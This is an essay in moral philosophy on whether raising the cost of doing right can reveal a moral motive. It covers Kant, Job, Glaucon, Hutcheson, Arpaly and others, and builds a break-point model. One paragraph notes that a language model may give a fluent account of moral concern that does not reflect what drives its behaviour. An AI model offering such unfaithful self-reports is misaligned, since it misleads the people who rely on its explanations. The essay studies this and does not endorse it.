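# Testing moral motives by raising the cost of doing right

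## Right actions, motives and the difficulty of observing them

In ethics, whether an action is right and why someone did it are separate questions. The best-known illustration is a shopkeeper Kant described in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). The shopkeeper could overcharge customers who don't know what things should cost, but he charges everyone the same price, even a child. A reputation for fair dealing brings in customers, and because "his advantage required it", Kant thought the man's honest service was not sufficient reason to believe that he cares about honesty.

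Suppose that a second grocer across the street charges the same prices because he thinks it wrong to profit from a customer's ignorance. The philosopher Velleman describes a similar pair: one shopkeeper gives correct change to attract customers, while the other would like to shortchange them and refrains only because cheating is forbidden. On an ordinary day, an observer will see both grocers charge the same prices and both shopkeepers give the same change. As long as honesty is profitable, the two motives lead to the same conduct, and more observation under the same conditions will not distinguish them. They lead to different conduct only when honesty stops being profitable. Kant thought this was the trouble with good conduct that has no moral ground. He called its agreement with morality "contingent and precarious", since a non-moral ground now and then produces right actions but more often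 produces wrong ones. A cost test of moral motives tries to reveal the difference by raising the cost of the right action and seeing who still does it.

### The basic terms

An action's moral worth is the credit the agent deserves for it, which depends on why the agent did it. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly describes two people who donate the same sum to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other only because her accountant urged her to. The compassionate donor deserves more praise, even though both gifts do equal good. People who aren't Kantians can accept this too. Arpaly points out that John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, held that the motive doesn't affect the morality of an action but greatly affects our estimate of the person.

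Right-making features are the facts that make an action right. A donation to famine relief is right because it feeds hungry people, not because it is tax-deductible. Arpaly uses this idea to explain what the grocer lacks. His reasons for charging fairly have nothing to do with what makes fair prices right, so it is an accident that he does the right thing, much as someone who picks up *Lolita* for the scandal happens to read a fine novel.

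A moral motive is a non-instrumental concern for an action's rightness or for the features that make it right. Someone has a moral motive if they visit a sick neighbour because the neighbour is lonely and want nothing else from the visit. Someone with an instrumental motive acts rightly only as a means to something else, such as pay, praise or safety. *Moral Worth and Knowing How to Respond to Reasons* (Cunningham, 2021) describes a shopper who avoids retailers that rely on sweatshop labour merely to fit in with ethically conscious friends.

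To test for a motive, an experimenter also needs something to vary and something to record. Private cost is what the agent gives up by acting rightly, in money, effort, time, risk or reward. For the grocer, it is the extra profit he forgoes each time he does not cheat. Moral stakes are how much good the action does, or how much harm it prevents, for others. Overcharging a poor family for a month's flour does much more harm than overcharging a rich customer by a penny. Private cost and moral stakes can vary independently, but they are easy to confuse because help that demands a lot of the helper is often badly needed. The break point is the private cost above which the agent stops doing the action. A commuter who will drive a colleague home only if the detour takes no more than twenty minutes has a break point of twenty minutes.

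### Caring that an action is right, and caring about what makes it right

The definition of a moral motive covers two attitudes, which philosophers call *de dicto* and *de re*. A person with a *de dicto* concern wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. A person with a *de re* concern cares about the things that in fact make actions right, such as a friend's welfare or a fair division, and may never think of them as "what is right". Howard (2021), in *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right*, illustrates the distinction with a man called Jules who wants to eat a Big Kahuna burger. Jules may have heard of Big Kahuna burgers and want one as such (*de dicto*), or he may want a particular burger he has seen, without knowing it is a Big Kahuna burger (*de re*).

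In *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, Tal and Tierney (2023) describe a professor who gives her students generous extensions during a pandemic. She may do it because she knows it is right. Or she may do it because she cares about her students' well-being, even though she mistakenly believes that university policy makes the extensions wrong. If she only wants good student evaluations, she has neither motive and is in the same position as the grocer.

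Philosophers disagree about which concern gives an action moral worth. As Tal and Tierney set out the debate, Paulina Sliwa and Zoë Johnson King require a concern for rightness itself, while Arpaly and Julia Markovits require a concern for the features that make an action right. Sliwa and Johnson King worry that the second concern leads to right action only by luck, since a person who simply likes to help might also help an art thief struggling with a heavy painting. Michael Smith went further than Arpaly and Markovits and called a purely *de dicto* motive a fetish, because good people care directly about honesty, justice, and their children and friends. Bosco's *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?* (2025) challenges that charge. A cost test does not have to settle this dispute, because both concerns count as moral motives on the definition above and both contrast with the grocer's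 motive.

Howard points out that Kant's shopkeeper, though selfish, desires to do what is right in the bare *de re* sense. He wants to treat his customers honestly, and treating them honestly is right. The definition must therefore specify a "non-instrumental" desire to exclude him, and a cost test has to take this distinction into account.

### Asking the agent

Asking the grocer why he charges fair prices may not reveal his motive, because he may lie. A reputation for honesty is more profitable when customers think the honesty is sincere, so a self-interested grocer and a principled one are likely to give the same answer as well as charge the same price.

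People can also be mistaken about their motives even when they answer truthfully. Kant doubted that anyone could rule out a hidden impulse of self-love behind a good deed. Even if the most searching self-examination found no motive except duty strong enough to explain the action, the real cause might still be selfish. He applied this doubt to acts of great sacrifice, so it is a problem for a cost test too.

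People can also fail to recognize their own moral motives. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is stealing. When he gets a perfect opportunity to turn Jim in, he cannot do it, and he blames his own weakness. On Arpaly's reading, Huck is unknowingly acting for a moral reason, because he has come to see Jim as a person. An interviewer who took Huck at his word would record no moral motive.

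Some experimental evidence supports the same conclusion. In five experiments with 3,190 participants, Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, found that people tend to recall having been more generous than they were, even when they were rewarded for accuracy. The error occurred mainly among people who had violated their own standards of fairness, and it disappeared when they did not see themselves as responsible for the violation. These participants misremembered what they had done, which one would expect to be easier to report than why they had done it.

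For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with moral statements on a nine-point scale. Before the participants read some of their answers aloud and explained them, a trick clipboard swapped two of the statements for their opposites, so that a person who had just opposed mass surveillance of e-mail now appeared to have supported it. About 69% of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals, and they often argued coherently for the view they had rejected minutes before. Those who said they held strong moral opinions corrected the reversals no more often than the rest. The experiment tested opinions and not motives for action, but it did show people giving, without apparent difficulty, reasons that cannot have been the reasons for their original answers.

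However, there is evidence that people can report the reasons for some of their choices fairly accurately. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had argued in an influential paper that people are largely unaware of the processes behind their choices and mostly construct their explanations afterwards. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, using choices between homes to rent and between films. Each participant made 100 choices between options with nine attributes, such as size or kitchen quality, and then reported how much each attribute had mattered. The researchers compared these reports with the weights a computational model estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Participants also described their own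 choices more accurately than observers who had seen all those choices, so they were probably not just inferring their reasons from their behaviour.

So people do sometimes know why they act, but hardly anyone has a reason to hide that they want a large kitchen. The pattern that Carlson and colleagues found suggests that people answer less accurately when the answer bears on whether they are decent, as answers about moral motives nearly always do.

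### Looking inside the agent

If testimony is unreliable, one might look for the motive in the brain. Hein, Morishima and colleagues (2016), in *The brain's functional network architecture reveals human motives*, start from the premise that motives are "not directly observable" and look for traces of them in how brain regions influence one another. *Ernst Fehr* (2016), Columbia University's notice for a lecture by one of the researchers, reports that the pattern of connections predicted different motives behind the same altruistic act with high accuracy, while activity in the same regions held no information about motives.

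This counts against the idea that motives are out of reach in principle. In practice, the method requires a scanner, a willing subject, and some independent way of knowing the motive in at least some cases, so that patterns can be matched to motives. *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism*, a review that covers 32 studies using functional magnetic resonance imaging, describes a distributed network rather than a single region. The network includes regions involved in valuing outcomes and in understanding other people's intentions. A helper who wants only to make a good impression also has to value outcomes and understand intentions, so activity in those regions does not by itself show which motive the helper has.

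Researchers can read every number inside an artificial agent and may still not know why it acts as it does. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) noted in *Doing the right thing for the right reason* that most modern agents' decision-making remained hard to interpret even with full access to the weights (the numerical settings learned in training) and the activations (the values computed as the system runs). Language models can at least answer questions about their motives, but a model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding, which Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), writing in *Nature*, call the facsimile problem. Such a model could give a fluent account of its concern for others whether or not that concern shaped its behaviour.

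### A test that uses only behaviour

Infants and animals cannot explain themselves, so researchers have had to infer what these subjects want from their behaviour, such as how hard they will work for a reward. Mao and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind and one also at Yale, proposed inferring moral motives in the same way. One advantage is that a purely behavioural measure could apply to both humans and artificial agents.

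Their example is a charity volunteer who may want to help the community or may want to impress a date. People tend to regard selfish volunteering as morally worse than not volunteering, according to research by George Newman and Daylian Cain that Mao and colleagues cite. An experimenter could test the volunteer's motive by assigning the date to work elsewhere, or by lengthening the shifts, and seeing whether the volunteer still turned up. Readers of novels make similar inferences. Flaubert's Emma Bovary sews clothes for the poor after a long illness but, as Arpaly notes, loses her interest in orphans as soon as her next lover comes along. After reading that, it is hard to go on thinking that she cared about the orphans.

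The proposed test is to raise the private cost of a right action in steps and record how often the agent still does it, and at what cost it stops. An agent with a moral motive should persist at costs that make an agent with an instrumental motive stop, while still responding normally to cost in a matched behaviour with no moral significance, called a neutral control. The test needs this control because some agents may be insensitive to costs of every kind.

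The claim in this form dates from the 2023 paper, which tried the test on simulated agents that could help a partner get fruit. The version for a workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, has the same title, *Doing the right thing for the right reason*. It makes the most general form of the claim, that morally motivated behaviour should persist despite rising cost "regardless of the nature of agent".

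Before data can support a claim that broad, researchers have to show that persisting at a higher cost is evidence of a moral motive. Whether stopping is evidence against one is a separate question. Researchers also need a way to measure cost sensitivity, meaning how much the frequency of a behaviour changes when its cost changes, in subjects as different as a rat, a toddler and a language model. Another question is what the experiments have found so far.

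## The argument that a moral motive outlasts rising costs

The idea of testing people's goodness by making them give something up to do right is much older than experimental psychology. It appears in the Book of Job, in Plato and in Kant. An experimenter can remove what someone gains by acting rightly, or can impose a loss on them for doing so. These are different tests, but the old stories often combine them.

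### Job, Glaucon's just man and Kant's honest man

In the Book of Job, God calls Job the most upright man on earth. Satan replies, in Biblia's *Job 1:8–2:7*, "Doth Job fear God for nought?" God has protected Job's household and blessed his work, so Job has benefited greatly from his piety. Satan predicts that Job will renounce God if he loses everything. God allows the trial as long as Satan doesn't harm Job's body. In one day Job loses his herds, nearly all his servants and his ten children, but he keeps worshipping. Satan then argues that a man will give up anything to save his life, and covers Job in sores. Job's wife tells him to curse God and die, and he refuses.

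Satan's first challenge tests Job by what psychologists call devaluation, which means removing or spoiling a suspected reward to see whether the behaviour continues without it. Losing the herds doesn't raise the private cost of piety, because they are gone whether or not Job curses God. The sores are harder to classify, since they would count as a cost of piety only if Job thought that renouncing God would end the pain, and his wife's advice suggests that it would do so only by killing him. The trial also works only if Job doesn't expect his reward to come back. At the end of the book God gives him twice what he had before, and if Job had foreseen that, he would have had a strong selfish reason to be patient.

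In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon then imagines a just man with such a ring. Honesty no longer earns the man a good name or keeps him out of trouble, since nobody can see what he does. He also gives up more by staying honest than he did before, since he could now take whatever he liked from the market. On the view Glaucon presents, any just man with the ring would behave exactly like an unjust one. Glaucon does not believe this himself and wants Socrates to refute it.

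Glaucon goes on to describe a man who remains just all his life. People give honours and gifts to those they think just, so an observer can't be sure whether this man is just "for justice's sake" or for what it brings him. Glaucon therefore takes away "the seeming" and gives him a reputation for the worst injustice, which lasts until his death. Those who prefer injustice add that his persecutors will whip him, rack him and burn his eyes with a branding-iron before they crucify him. He loses a reward and suffers terribly at the same time. Neither honours nor comfort can explain his justice if he holds out. But if he gives in, the observer can't tell whether he only ever wanted the honours or cared a great deal about justice and couldn't stand the rack.

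In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant imagines telling a ten-year-old boy about an honest man whom others press harder and harder to join them in slandering an innocent person, such as Anne Boleyn when Henry VIII accused her. The man turns down their offers of gifts and high rank. Then his best friends drop him, his relatives threaten to disinherit him, powerful people threaten to persecute him, and a prince threatens his freedom and his life. Finally his own family, facing destitution, beg him to yield. He never wavers, and Kant expects the boy's approval to turn into admiration, then amazement, then veneration.

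Nearly everything in this story is a private cost in the strict sense, because the man could avoid it by telling the lie. Even refusing the bribe is a cost, since he gives up a rank he could have had. The exception is the last step, his family's distress, which is a harm to other people and so gives him a moral reason to yield as well as a private one. Kant remarks that virtue is worth so much here "only because it costs so much". He explains that a pure motive shows most clearly once everything that people count as part of happiness has gone from the reasons for acting.

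Earlier in the same book, Kant uses the threat of death to test two kinds of behaviour. A man claims that he can't resist his lust. Kant asks what he would do if he were to be hanged immediately after satisfying it, and has no doubt that he would control himself. Kant then asks whether the man could refuse if his ruler ordered him, on pain of the same death, to give false evidence against an honourable man. This resembles a comparison with a neutral control, because the penalty is the same and only the refusal to lie is supposed to have a moral motive. But Kant doesn't predict that the man would refuse. The man "would perhaps not venture to affirm" what he would do and would admit only that refusing is possible. Kant needed only a claim about what people can do, because he was arguing that they discover their freedom through the moral law.

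### The premises

The modern version also mixes reward and cost. Mao and colleagues treat sending the charity volunteer's date elsewhere and lengthening the shifts as two ways of devaluing the payoff. The reasoning behind their test has four steps:

1. An agent with only an instrumental motive does the right thing for the sake of some payoff, and continues only while the payoff exceeds the private cost.
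2. An agent with a moral motive has a reason to do the right thing that does not depend on that payoff.
3. When the cost rises above the payoff, the instrumental agent has no sufficient reason to continue, while the moral agent still has a further reason.
4. So a rising cost should stop the instrumental agent sooner.

The first premise follows almost directly from the definition of an instrumental motive, if the agent notices the cost and responds to it. Someone acting from habit may do neither. The second premise is also true by definition, but it doesn't establish how strong the moral reason is. One person may care sincerely but only slightly about feeding the hungry, while another wants a date very badly. The sincere person still has a reason to help once the cost exceeds the payoff, but a little more cost may outweigh it.

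The conclusion therefore needs a further assumption, such as that both agents have the same payoff to gain, or that the moral agent's concern is strong enough to make up for a smaller payoff. A moral motive doesn't by definition guarantee either.

### Never stopping, stopping later, and stopping for different reasons

The argument can seem to support three predictions: that moral agents never stop doing right, that they stop later than instrumental agents, and that their stopping point depends on different things than an instrumental agent's does.

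Kant held that reason presents the moral law as a principle "not to be outweighed by any sensible conditions", but this claim concerns the law's authority and does not predict that moral agents never stop. He was much less confident about people. He thought that only a holy will would be incapable of going against the moral law, and that human virtue can never be perfect. Mao and colleagues likewise accept that even an intrinsically motivated volunteer will eventually respond to longer shifts.

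If having a moral motive required acting on it at any cost, very few people would have one. In *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns*, Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2024) gave participants in Bonn a choice between money for themselves and a €350 donation that would pay to treat five tuberculosis patients in India and, statistically, save one life. Some participants made this choice for each of 21 amounts from €0 to €200. When their choices were anonymous, 72% of them switched from the donation to the money as the amount rose, and 48% preferred the donation to €100. So at least a fifth of them turned down €100 to help the patients but would have taken some larger amount on the list. It would be strange to say that these people had no concern for the patients because they wouldn't give up €200.

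The participants who chose the donation at every price don't confirm the prediction either, since any of them might have taken €300, and no finite list of prices could show that someone would never stop choosing the donation. Bénabou and colleagues call such people "observationally deontological" because their choices on the list match those of someone who would not do wrong at any price. In their model, people who do weigh costs can make the same choices if they care enough about looking good.

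The prediction that moral agents stop later is more modest, and it is roughly what Mao and colleagues had in mind. It is true if everything else is equal. If two people stand to gain the same reward, the one who also cares about the outcome will put up with more. But an experimenter seldom knows whether the rewards are equal. An experimenter who knew how much private reward each person gets from helping would already know most of what there is to know about their motives.

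The remaining prediction is about what changes an agent's break point, the cost at which it stops doing the right thing. An instrumental agent's break point should fall when the payoff disappears and hardly change when the action does more good. A moral agent's break point should rise with the moral stakes and fall little when the payoff disappears. On this reading, a moral agent may have a low break point and an instrumental agent a very high one. A small model shows why changes in the break point are a better test of motive than its level.

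### Two volunteers

Suppose that an agent goes on helping as long as the private cost is no greater than

c* = w·s + r

where w is the strength of the agent's moral concern, s is the moral stakes and r is the private reward. The break point is c*.

Suppose two volunteers work at a charity kitchen, and everything is measured in hours of travel a week. Travel is a better cost to use than longer shifts, because a longer shift may also feed more people, which would raise the stakes along with the cost. Volunteer A cares a good deal about the people who eat there (w = 6) and gets a small personal benefit, such as a free dinner (r = 2). Volunteer B cares about them slightly (w = 1) and mostly wants to impress a date who works the same shift (r = 9). In an ordinary week, s = 1.

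| Condition | A stops above | B stops above |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards in place, ordinary stakes | 8 hours | 10 hours |
| Rewards removed, ordinary stakes | 6 hours | 1 hour |
| Rewards in place, stakes doubled | 14 hours | 11 hours |

If the kitchen kept moving further out of town, A would give up once the journeys took more than 8 hours a week, and B would carry on until they took more than 10. An experimenter who only tested them by lengthening the journeys would conclude that B is the more moral volunteer, when in fact A is.

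If the date leaves for another charity and the free dinners end, A's break point falls from 8 hours to 6, and B's from 10 to 1. Suppose instead that both rewards remain, but the only other kitchen in town has closed and each shift now feeds twice as many people. A will then travel for up to 14 hours and B for up to 11.

These changes reveal r and w, which the original comparison did not show. Removing the reward lowers the break point by r, which is 2 for A and 9 for B. Doubling the stakes from 1 to 2 raises it by w, which is 6 for A and 1 for B. Without the reward, the break point is w·s, so at ordinary stakes it gives a second estimate of w, which should again be 6 for A and 1 for B. If the two estimates of a volunteer's moral concern disagree, the model is wrong about that volunteer.

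The algebra also shows when raising the cost alone gives the right ranking. With the rewards in place, A outlasts B only if

(w_A − w_B)·s > r_B − r_A

which here means 5s > 7, or stakes above 1.4. Below that level B's larger private reward matters more than A's greater concern. The same two people, with the same motives, can therefore change places in a cost test because the experimenter chose a more serious or a more trivial form of help.

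A neutral control does not necessarily solve this problem. B may dislike a long bus ride to the shops as much as anybody, yet put up with a longer ride than A to reach the kitchen. The control would identify someone who ignores costs in general, but not B, who persists because of a reward attached to helping.

The control would work better if the neutral activity offered the same reward. Suppose neither volunteer has any interest in pottery, but a pottery class serves A the same free dinner and B's date also attends. A would travel 2 hours for the class and B would travel 9. Subtracting these from the original break points of 8 and 10 leaves 6 hours for A and 1 for B, which are the strengths of their moral concern.

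A break point measures the total strength of the agent's motives for an action. To find out which kinds of motives they are, an experimenter has to vary the reward and the stakes as well as the cost.

In the Bonn experiment, a private reward raised people's break points. Bénabou and colleagues told some participants in advance that they would have to read their decisions aloud to a committee of three people. Among those who used the price list, 72% of the observed participants chose the donation over €100, compared with 48% of the anonymous ones. The donation would do the same good at the same price in both conditions, so the difference must have come from what the participants stood to gain or lose in other people's eyes. Someone who saw only the observed group would have overestimated how much its members cared about the patients.

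### An eighteenth-century version of the sum

Francis Hutcheson, a professor at Glasgow, proposed a similar calculation in the eighteenth century. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson* explains, he was opposing the self-interest theories of Thomas Hobbes and Bernard Mandeville. The subtitle of his book's first edition described an attempt "to introduce a Mathematical Calculation in Subjects of Morality".

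Hutcheson held that self-love sometimes assists benevolence and sometimes opposes it. To measure benevolence, an observer should start with the good done, subtract self-love if it assisted, and add it if benevolence had to overcome it. Lapham's Quarterly's *Miscellany* gives the formula for the second case as b = (m + i)/a, where b is benevolence, m is the amount of good done, i is the private interest the agent gave up and a is the agent's ability. An editor's note in the modernized Hutcheson text *Ideas of virtue and moral good* calls the equations pseudo-mathematical and reports that Hutcheson dropped all of them from the final edition.

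His still-useful qualification is that a private advantage reduces the credit due to benevolence only if, without it, the agent would not have acted or would have done less good. Suppose the trip to the kitchen takes 5 hours a week. A would make it without the free dinner, so the dinner takes nothing away from A's benevolence. B would stay at home without the date. Removing the rewards would immediately show the difference between the two volunteers, even though both had turned up every week before.

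### What the model takes for granted

Both calculations assume that motives add up, but they may interact. If the free dinner makes A feel more like an employee than a helper, it weakens A's moral concern, and removing it would strengthen that concern again. A's break point would then fall by less than 2 hours, and the experimenter would underestimate how much the dinner had been worth to A. Stakes can also affect rewards. If B's date is more impressed by a shift that feeds twice as many people, doubling the stakes also increases B's reward and makes B look more caring than B is. A careful experimenter would therefore remove the rewards before changing the stakes. Doubling the stakes should then raise A's break point from 6 hours to 12, and B's only from 1 to 2.

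The model also keeps the reward fixed while the cost rises, which is doubtful when the reward is a good reputation. In the model of Bénabou and colleagues, an agent helps while the cost is below v·e, the agent's concern multiplied by the good done, plus whatever helping adds to the agent's image. This has the same form as w·s + r, but how much helping improves an image depends on who else would help at that cost. Nearly everyone helps when the cost is low, so helping reveals little about any of them. As the cost rises, mostly the more caring people still help, and helping becomes better evidence of a good character. B's date may not notice a ten-minute walk to the kitchen but may be very impressed by a three-hour bus ride. The reward then grows with the cost and keeps B going for longer. The paper's *Online Appendix* gives an exception. If people's levels of concern are spread evenly over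 a range, helping improves an agent's image by the same amount at every cost, so the break point is the agent's concern plus a constant, up to the highest price on offer.

Comparing A with B also requires a common scale for cost, and an hour on a bus may be a much greater burden for one of them than for the other. Hutcheson partly allowed for such differences by dividing by ability, so that the same amount of good is evidence of less virtue in someone who could do more. Bénabou, Falk and Tirole (2019), in *Narratives, Imperatives and Moral Reasoning*, allow for differences in self-control. In their model a person experiences a cost c as c/β, where β is at most 1 and is lower for people with less self-control. Adding this to the volunteer model gives

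c* = β(w·s + r)

If A's β is 0.5, A stops above 4 hours with the reward in place and above 3 without it. A seems to care half as much as before, although w is still 6.

One solution is to compare each person's own responses before comparing people. With β at 0.5, doubling the stakes raises A's break point by 3 hours, and removing the reward lowers it by 1. The ratio is three to one, the same as when β was 1, because β cancels out. For B the ratio is one to nine, whatever B's self-control. These ratios show how much of a person's motivation to help is moral, which is different from how strongly the person cares. Someone with w = 1 and no private reward would have a purely moral motive but would still stop after an hour. The difference matters to philosophers such as Arpaly who tie praise to the strength of a person's concern.

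The agent also has to know the cost. Hutcheson held that an unforeseen difficulty makes a kind action no more virtuous, because self-love had no chance to oppose the action. If A's bus breaks down and the journey takes 12 hours, A has not shown a willingness to travel for 12 hours. An experimenter should therefore announce each new cost before the agent chooses. Real agents seldom stop at one exact point as the volunteers do, so researchers often measure how quickly the behaviour becomes less frequent as the cost rises. One such measure is price elasticity, the percentage change in a behaviour for a one per cent change in its price.

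Hutcheson thought that overcoming a cost gives other people more proof of a person's virtue but doesn't increase that virtue. In the original wording, which Faded Page (2010) reproduces, his rule for adding and subtracting self-interest explains only the "external Marks" that people have to go by because they can't see into each other's hearts. He thought that someone who has enough benevolence to overcome any difficulty, but never meets one, is just as virtuous as someone who has overcome many.

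## Whether moral worth depends on what the agent would do at a higher cost

Hutcheson was judging people when he wrote that someone who never meets a difficulty may be as virtuous as someone who has overcome many. Most philosophers who write about moral worth judge single actions. Suppose a woman gives £20 to famine relief because people are hungry, but would have given nothing if the charity had asked for £200. She did the right thing for a good reason. Philosophers disagree about whether her unwillingness to give £200 reduces the moral worth of giving £20.

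### Right actions that are no accident

Kant's remark that good conduct without a moral ground is only "contingent and precarious" applies to every nonmoral motive, not only self-interest. Herman (1981) built on this remark in *On the Value of Acting From the Motive of Duty*, arguing that a moral motive must give the agent an interest in the rightness of what he does, so that its being right is "the nonaccidental effect of the agent's concern". The grocer has no such interest. Herman thought the same of the naturally helpful person who would help an art thief as readily as he would help an artist.

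As Tal and Tierney note, nearly everyone in the debate agrees that accidents have no moral worth. The disagreement is about what makes a right action an accident. People often call a success accidental when it could easily have been a failure. For example, the grocer would cheat if cheating paid, and the helper would carry the stolen painting to the van. On this reading, a right action is accidental unless the agent would still have done it in somewhat different circumstances. The extent to which an agent would still act rightly if circumstances were different is called counterfactual robustness. A higher private cost is one such difference, so if moral worth requires robustness, the woman's refusal to give £200 may count against her gift of £20.

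Arpaly challenges this reading with a thought experiment about an economy in which an invisible hand makes the profit motive reliably produce right actions. The grocer in this economy is dependably honest, but it still seems an accident that he does right, because his reasons for charging fair prices have nothing to do with what makes them fair. Dependable good conduct is therefore not enough for moral worth, though it might still be necessary.

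A handout on her paper, from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, points out that "no accident" is ambiguous. The phrase can mean that it is no accident that this motive produced a right action, or that it is no accident that this agent did the right thing. Arpaly's account has a separate clause for each meaning.

### The same reasons, with more or less concern

Under Arpaly's right reasons clause, an agent is praiseworthy for a right action if she did it in response to the features that make it right. Wanting to do right is not enough. Arpaly imagines an extremist, Ron, who very much wants to kill Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish and he believes that killing is wrong only when the victim is a fellow Jew. Ron wants to do the right thing and does it, but for a morally irrelevant reason, so he deserves no credit.

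The concern clause adds that, other things being equal, an agent is more praiseworthy the stronger the moral concern that led to her action. Arpaly illustrates it with three philanthropists. The first cares so much about other people that she would go on helping them through a severe depression that made it hard to pay attention to anyone else. The second is benevolence's "fair-weather friend", who helps as long as she has no serious problems on her mind. The third is capricious. When a charity's call wakes her on a Sunday morning, she thinks "Oh, why not?" and gives, provided that her credit card is close enough to the bed.

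Kant would have said that the persistent philanthropist acts from duty and the fair-weather one from inclination. Arpaly denies that their motives differ in kind, because both help for moral reasons and the persistent one just cares more. She compares them to two people who go to the gym for their health, one of whom is more devoted to it. Even the capricious philanthropist acts for moral reasons. Someone who is eating chocolate cake and asks on a whim for milk instead of cream in her coffee is presumably thinking of her health, though nobody would call her serious about it.

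These cases are a problem for using a rising cost to separate moral agents from instrumental ones. All three women have a moral motive, but they would stop at very different points. In the model of the two volunteers, they differ in w, the strength of their concern, and none of them needs a private reward. An experimenter who took the capricious philanthropist's early exit as a sign of an ulterior motive would be mistaken.

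If the difference lies in how much they care, we need to know what it is to care more. Arpaly argues that it isn't conscious endorsement, since two people may approve equally of a political cause while only one of them turns up at the demonstration. Nor is it strength of feeling at a given moment, since a thirsty person can feel the desire for a drink more keenly than her concern for her friends. Because there is no agreed theory of desire, Arpaly offers three "modestly reliable" signs of deep concern: a person's emotions, what she notices, and how hard it is to deter her. Arpaly writes of the third sign, "The more you care about something, the more it takes to stop you", again other things being equal.

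Persistence is only a sign of good motives, and it can mislead. In one of Arpaly's examples, a teacher, Steve, has not missed a class in twenty-six years. This speaks well of him because it suggests devotion to his students, but it would not if he had a blind work ethic and would have been just as punctual managing child workers in an unsafe fireworks factory. Long service may also be very weak evidence because, as Arpaly remarks, a person can be a fair-weather friend for many years if conditions stay easy.

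In a later book with Timothy Schroeder, Nomy Arpaly made it clearer that credit depends on the concern that goes into the action. Suppose a moral saint and a person of average good will each give directions to a lost motorist. The saint might have walked ten miles to help and the other person would not, but giving directions takes little good will from anyone. Both actions show the same modest concern, so both deserve the same credit. Someone who helps others while depressed deserves more, because helping then takes more concern.

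Some philosophers think that even this gives strength of concern too much importance. Zoë Johnson King, whom Tal and Tierney quote, accepts that a person with stronger moral concern is more praiseworthy overall, but she thinks the extra praise is for the person's character, not for the right action. If she is right, the persistent philanthropist is a better person than the fair-weather one, but her donation has no more moral worth. An experimenter who measured both women's break points perfectly would then learn about their characters, not about the moral worth of their donations.

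### The dog-lover

In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Markovits (2010) describes a fanatical dog-lover who performs a dangerous rescue to save strangers. If her dog had needed her at the same moment, she would have abandoned the strangers to save it. Even if that would have been wrong, Markovits does not think it makes the actual rescue any less creditable. On her account, an action has moral worth if the agent's reasons for doing it are the reasons that morally justify it, and the dog-lover risked her life because the strangers were in danger.

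The dog-lover would fail the test if saving the strangers meant losing her dog. Most people would still praise her for saving them, and it would be odd to say she deserves less credit because of a choice she never had to make. The example is a problem for any view on which moral worth requires that an agent would do right no matter what she had to give up.

Markovits does allow cost to affect how much praise an action deserves, but in a different way. In a later paper she calls a right action heroic if most of the people judging it would not have had the moral strength to do it themselves. This compares what the hero did with what others would have done at the same cost, so it doesn't depend on what the hero would have done at a higher cost. Laura Fearnley, who defends a robustness requirement, objects that Wonder Woman's rescue of a group of children is no less praiseworthy because Superman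 would have done the same. The objection seems right about the rescue itself, though people may still need some idea of what others would do to judge how hard it was.

Paulina Sliwa agrees that a person's conduct in other situations does not determine what that person deserves for this one. But she thinks that someone who acts on a right-making feature may still do the right thing too much by luck. In her example, Jean gives a friend a lift to an important meeting to spare the friend a great embarrassment. Sliwa asks what Jean would have done if the only way to prevent the embarrassment had been to kill the friend's ex-boyfriend. If Jean was moved only by the desire to spare her friend, it was lucky that a lift was enough. Sliwa therefore holds that moral worth requires the agent to want to do what is right and to know that the action is right. Someone who knows this could not easily have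 been mistaken about it, so she does not do the right thing by luck.

Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, finds the example unfair to Jean. Few people want to help so indiscriminately, and someone who would gladly help a friend set up a computer would not necessarily help her set off a nuclear bomb. Isserow also cites Thomas Hurka's reply to Herman that a dutiful person may help the art thief too, if she mistakenly believes that the duty to help people comes before the duty to respect property. According to Pomona College's *What is the Motive of Duty?* (2023), students in a class on Herman's paper made a similar point. One gave the example of a donor who, out of duty, gives so much famine aid that she wipes out farming in the country she wanted to help. Any motive, including a sense of duty, can go wrong when the agent has false beliefs.

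Sliwa's appeal to knowledge deals with that problem but raises another. Isserow thinks that two demands are in tension. One is that worthy actions not be right by accident. The other, which she calls the pertinence constraint, is that only the motives that actually led the agent to act should count. Knowledge requires a stable connection with the truth, so a theory that requires knowledge also depends on what the agent would believe in other circumstances. Isserow thinks that this excludes people who deserve praise. For example, John sees a child drowning in the sea. He is unsure whether a rescue would violate duties he has to himself, and is only slightly more confident than not that he ought to attempt it. He jumps in and saves her. He did not know that the rescue was right, but it seems harsh to deny him credit for a risk he took out of concern to do right.

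### A heavier dog and an absent audience

Isserow's solution starts with two cases. She imagines diving into dangerous rapids to save her poodle. Back on the bank, a bystander tells her that she deserves no praise, because she wouldn't have jumped in for a heavier dog such as a Great Dane. She may not have, but that is no reason to withhold praise. Suppose the bystander instead says that she wouldn't have jumped in if nobody had been watching. If that is true, the rescue does seem to lose its moral worth.

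Both remarks are about what she would have done in other circumstances, but Isserow explains that only the one about the audience reveals something about her actual motive, which was to win admiration rather than to save the poodle from danger. The one about the Great Dane does not. Isserow thinks philosophers have gone wrong in treating facts about what an agent would have done as important in themselves, when they matter only for what they reveal.

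Her two cases correspond to the two kinds of test that the old stories about Job and the just man combined. A heavier dog raises the cost of the rescue, while sending the audience away devalues it by removing the reward. If a rescuer stops when the audience leaves, an observer learns that she wanted the reward. Stopping when the cost rises shows only that the cost was too high for her, and she might still have wanted either to save the dog or to impress the audience.

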